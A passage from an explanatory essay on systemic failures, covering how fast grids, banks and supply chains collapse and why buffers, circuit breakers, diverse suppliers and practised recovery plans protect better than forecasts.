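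The time available to respond differs even more. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected, so only an automatic system could have used a forecast of the cascade's growth. The run on Silicon Valley Bank took less than two days, which is enough time for a central bank to respond if it has already prepared a loan. A shortage may take months to spread from factory to factory, so a forecast made after the trigger could be very valuable.

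### Protection without a forecast

Even a good model of banking crises raises about six false alarms for every correct one. Much of the protection therefore has to work without an alarm. Helbing recommends backup systems that run on different principles from the original, weak points designed to break like a fuse, ways to slow or disconnect parts of a system, and contingency plans that people have practised. He doesn't estimate what these measures would cost.

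Buffers absorb losses whatever their cause. A bank's buffer is its equity, and a power grid's is its spare capacity. Spare capacity sits idle most of the time, as in the earlier examples of the three power lines and the cloud service. Larger buffers can also encourage people to take more risk.

Circuit breakers stop a process before it can feed on itself. A five-second pause ended the fall in futures prices during the Flash Crash, and a limit on retries can keep a service from being swamped, though some customers are refused. But people react to circuit breakers. China introduced market-wide trading halts on 4 January 2016. The halts closed the market early that day and again on 7 January, probably in part because traders rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator then suspended the halts. A breaker designed for the wrong fault can also do harm, as Spain's automatic defences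 may have done when they disconnected customers while voltage was rising.

A second supplier gives much less protection if both suppliers can fail from the same cause. Suppose a bank uses two cloud providers, and each is down 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If the outages are unrelated, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from failures in something both rely on, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long. In either case, the bank pays for the second provider and has to keep its programs and records working on both.

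Practising recovery takes staff time, and a realistic exercise on live systems can cause an outage. It is still often the cheapest of these measures, and an untested plan may not work when needed. Silicon Valley Bank had never tested its procedure for borrowing, and Amazon's engineers had no procedure for ending their server manager's collapse.
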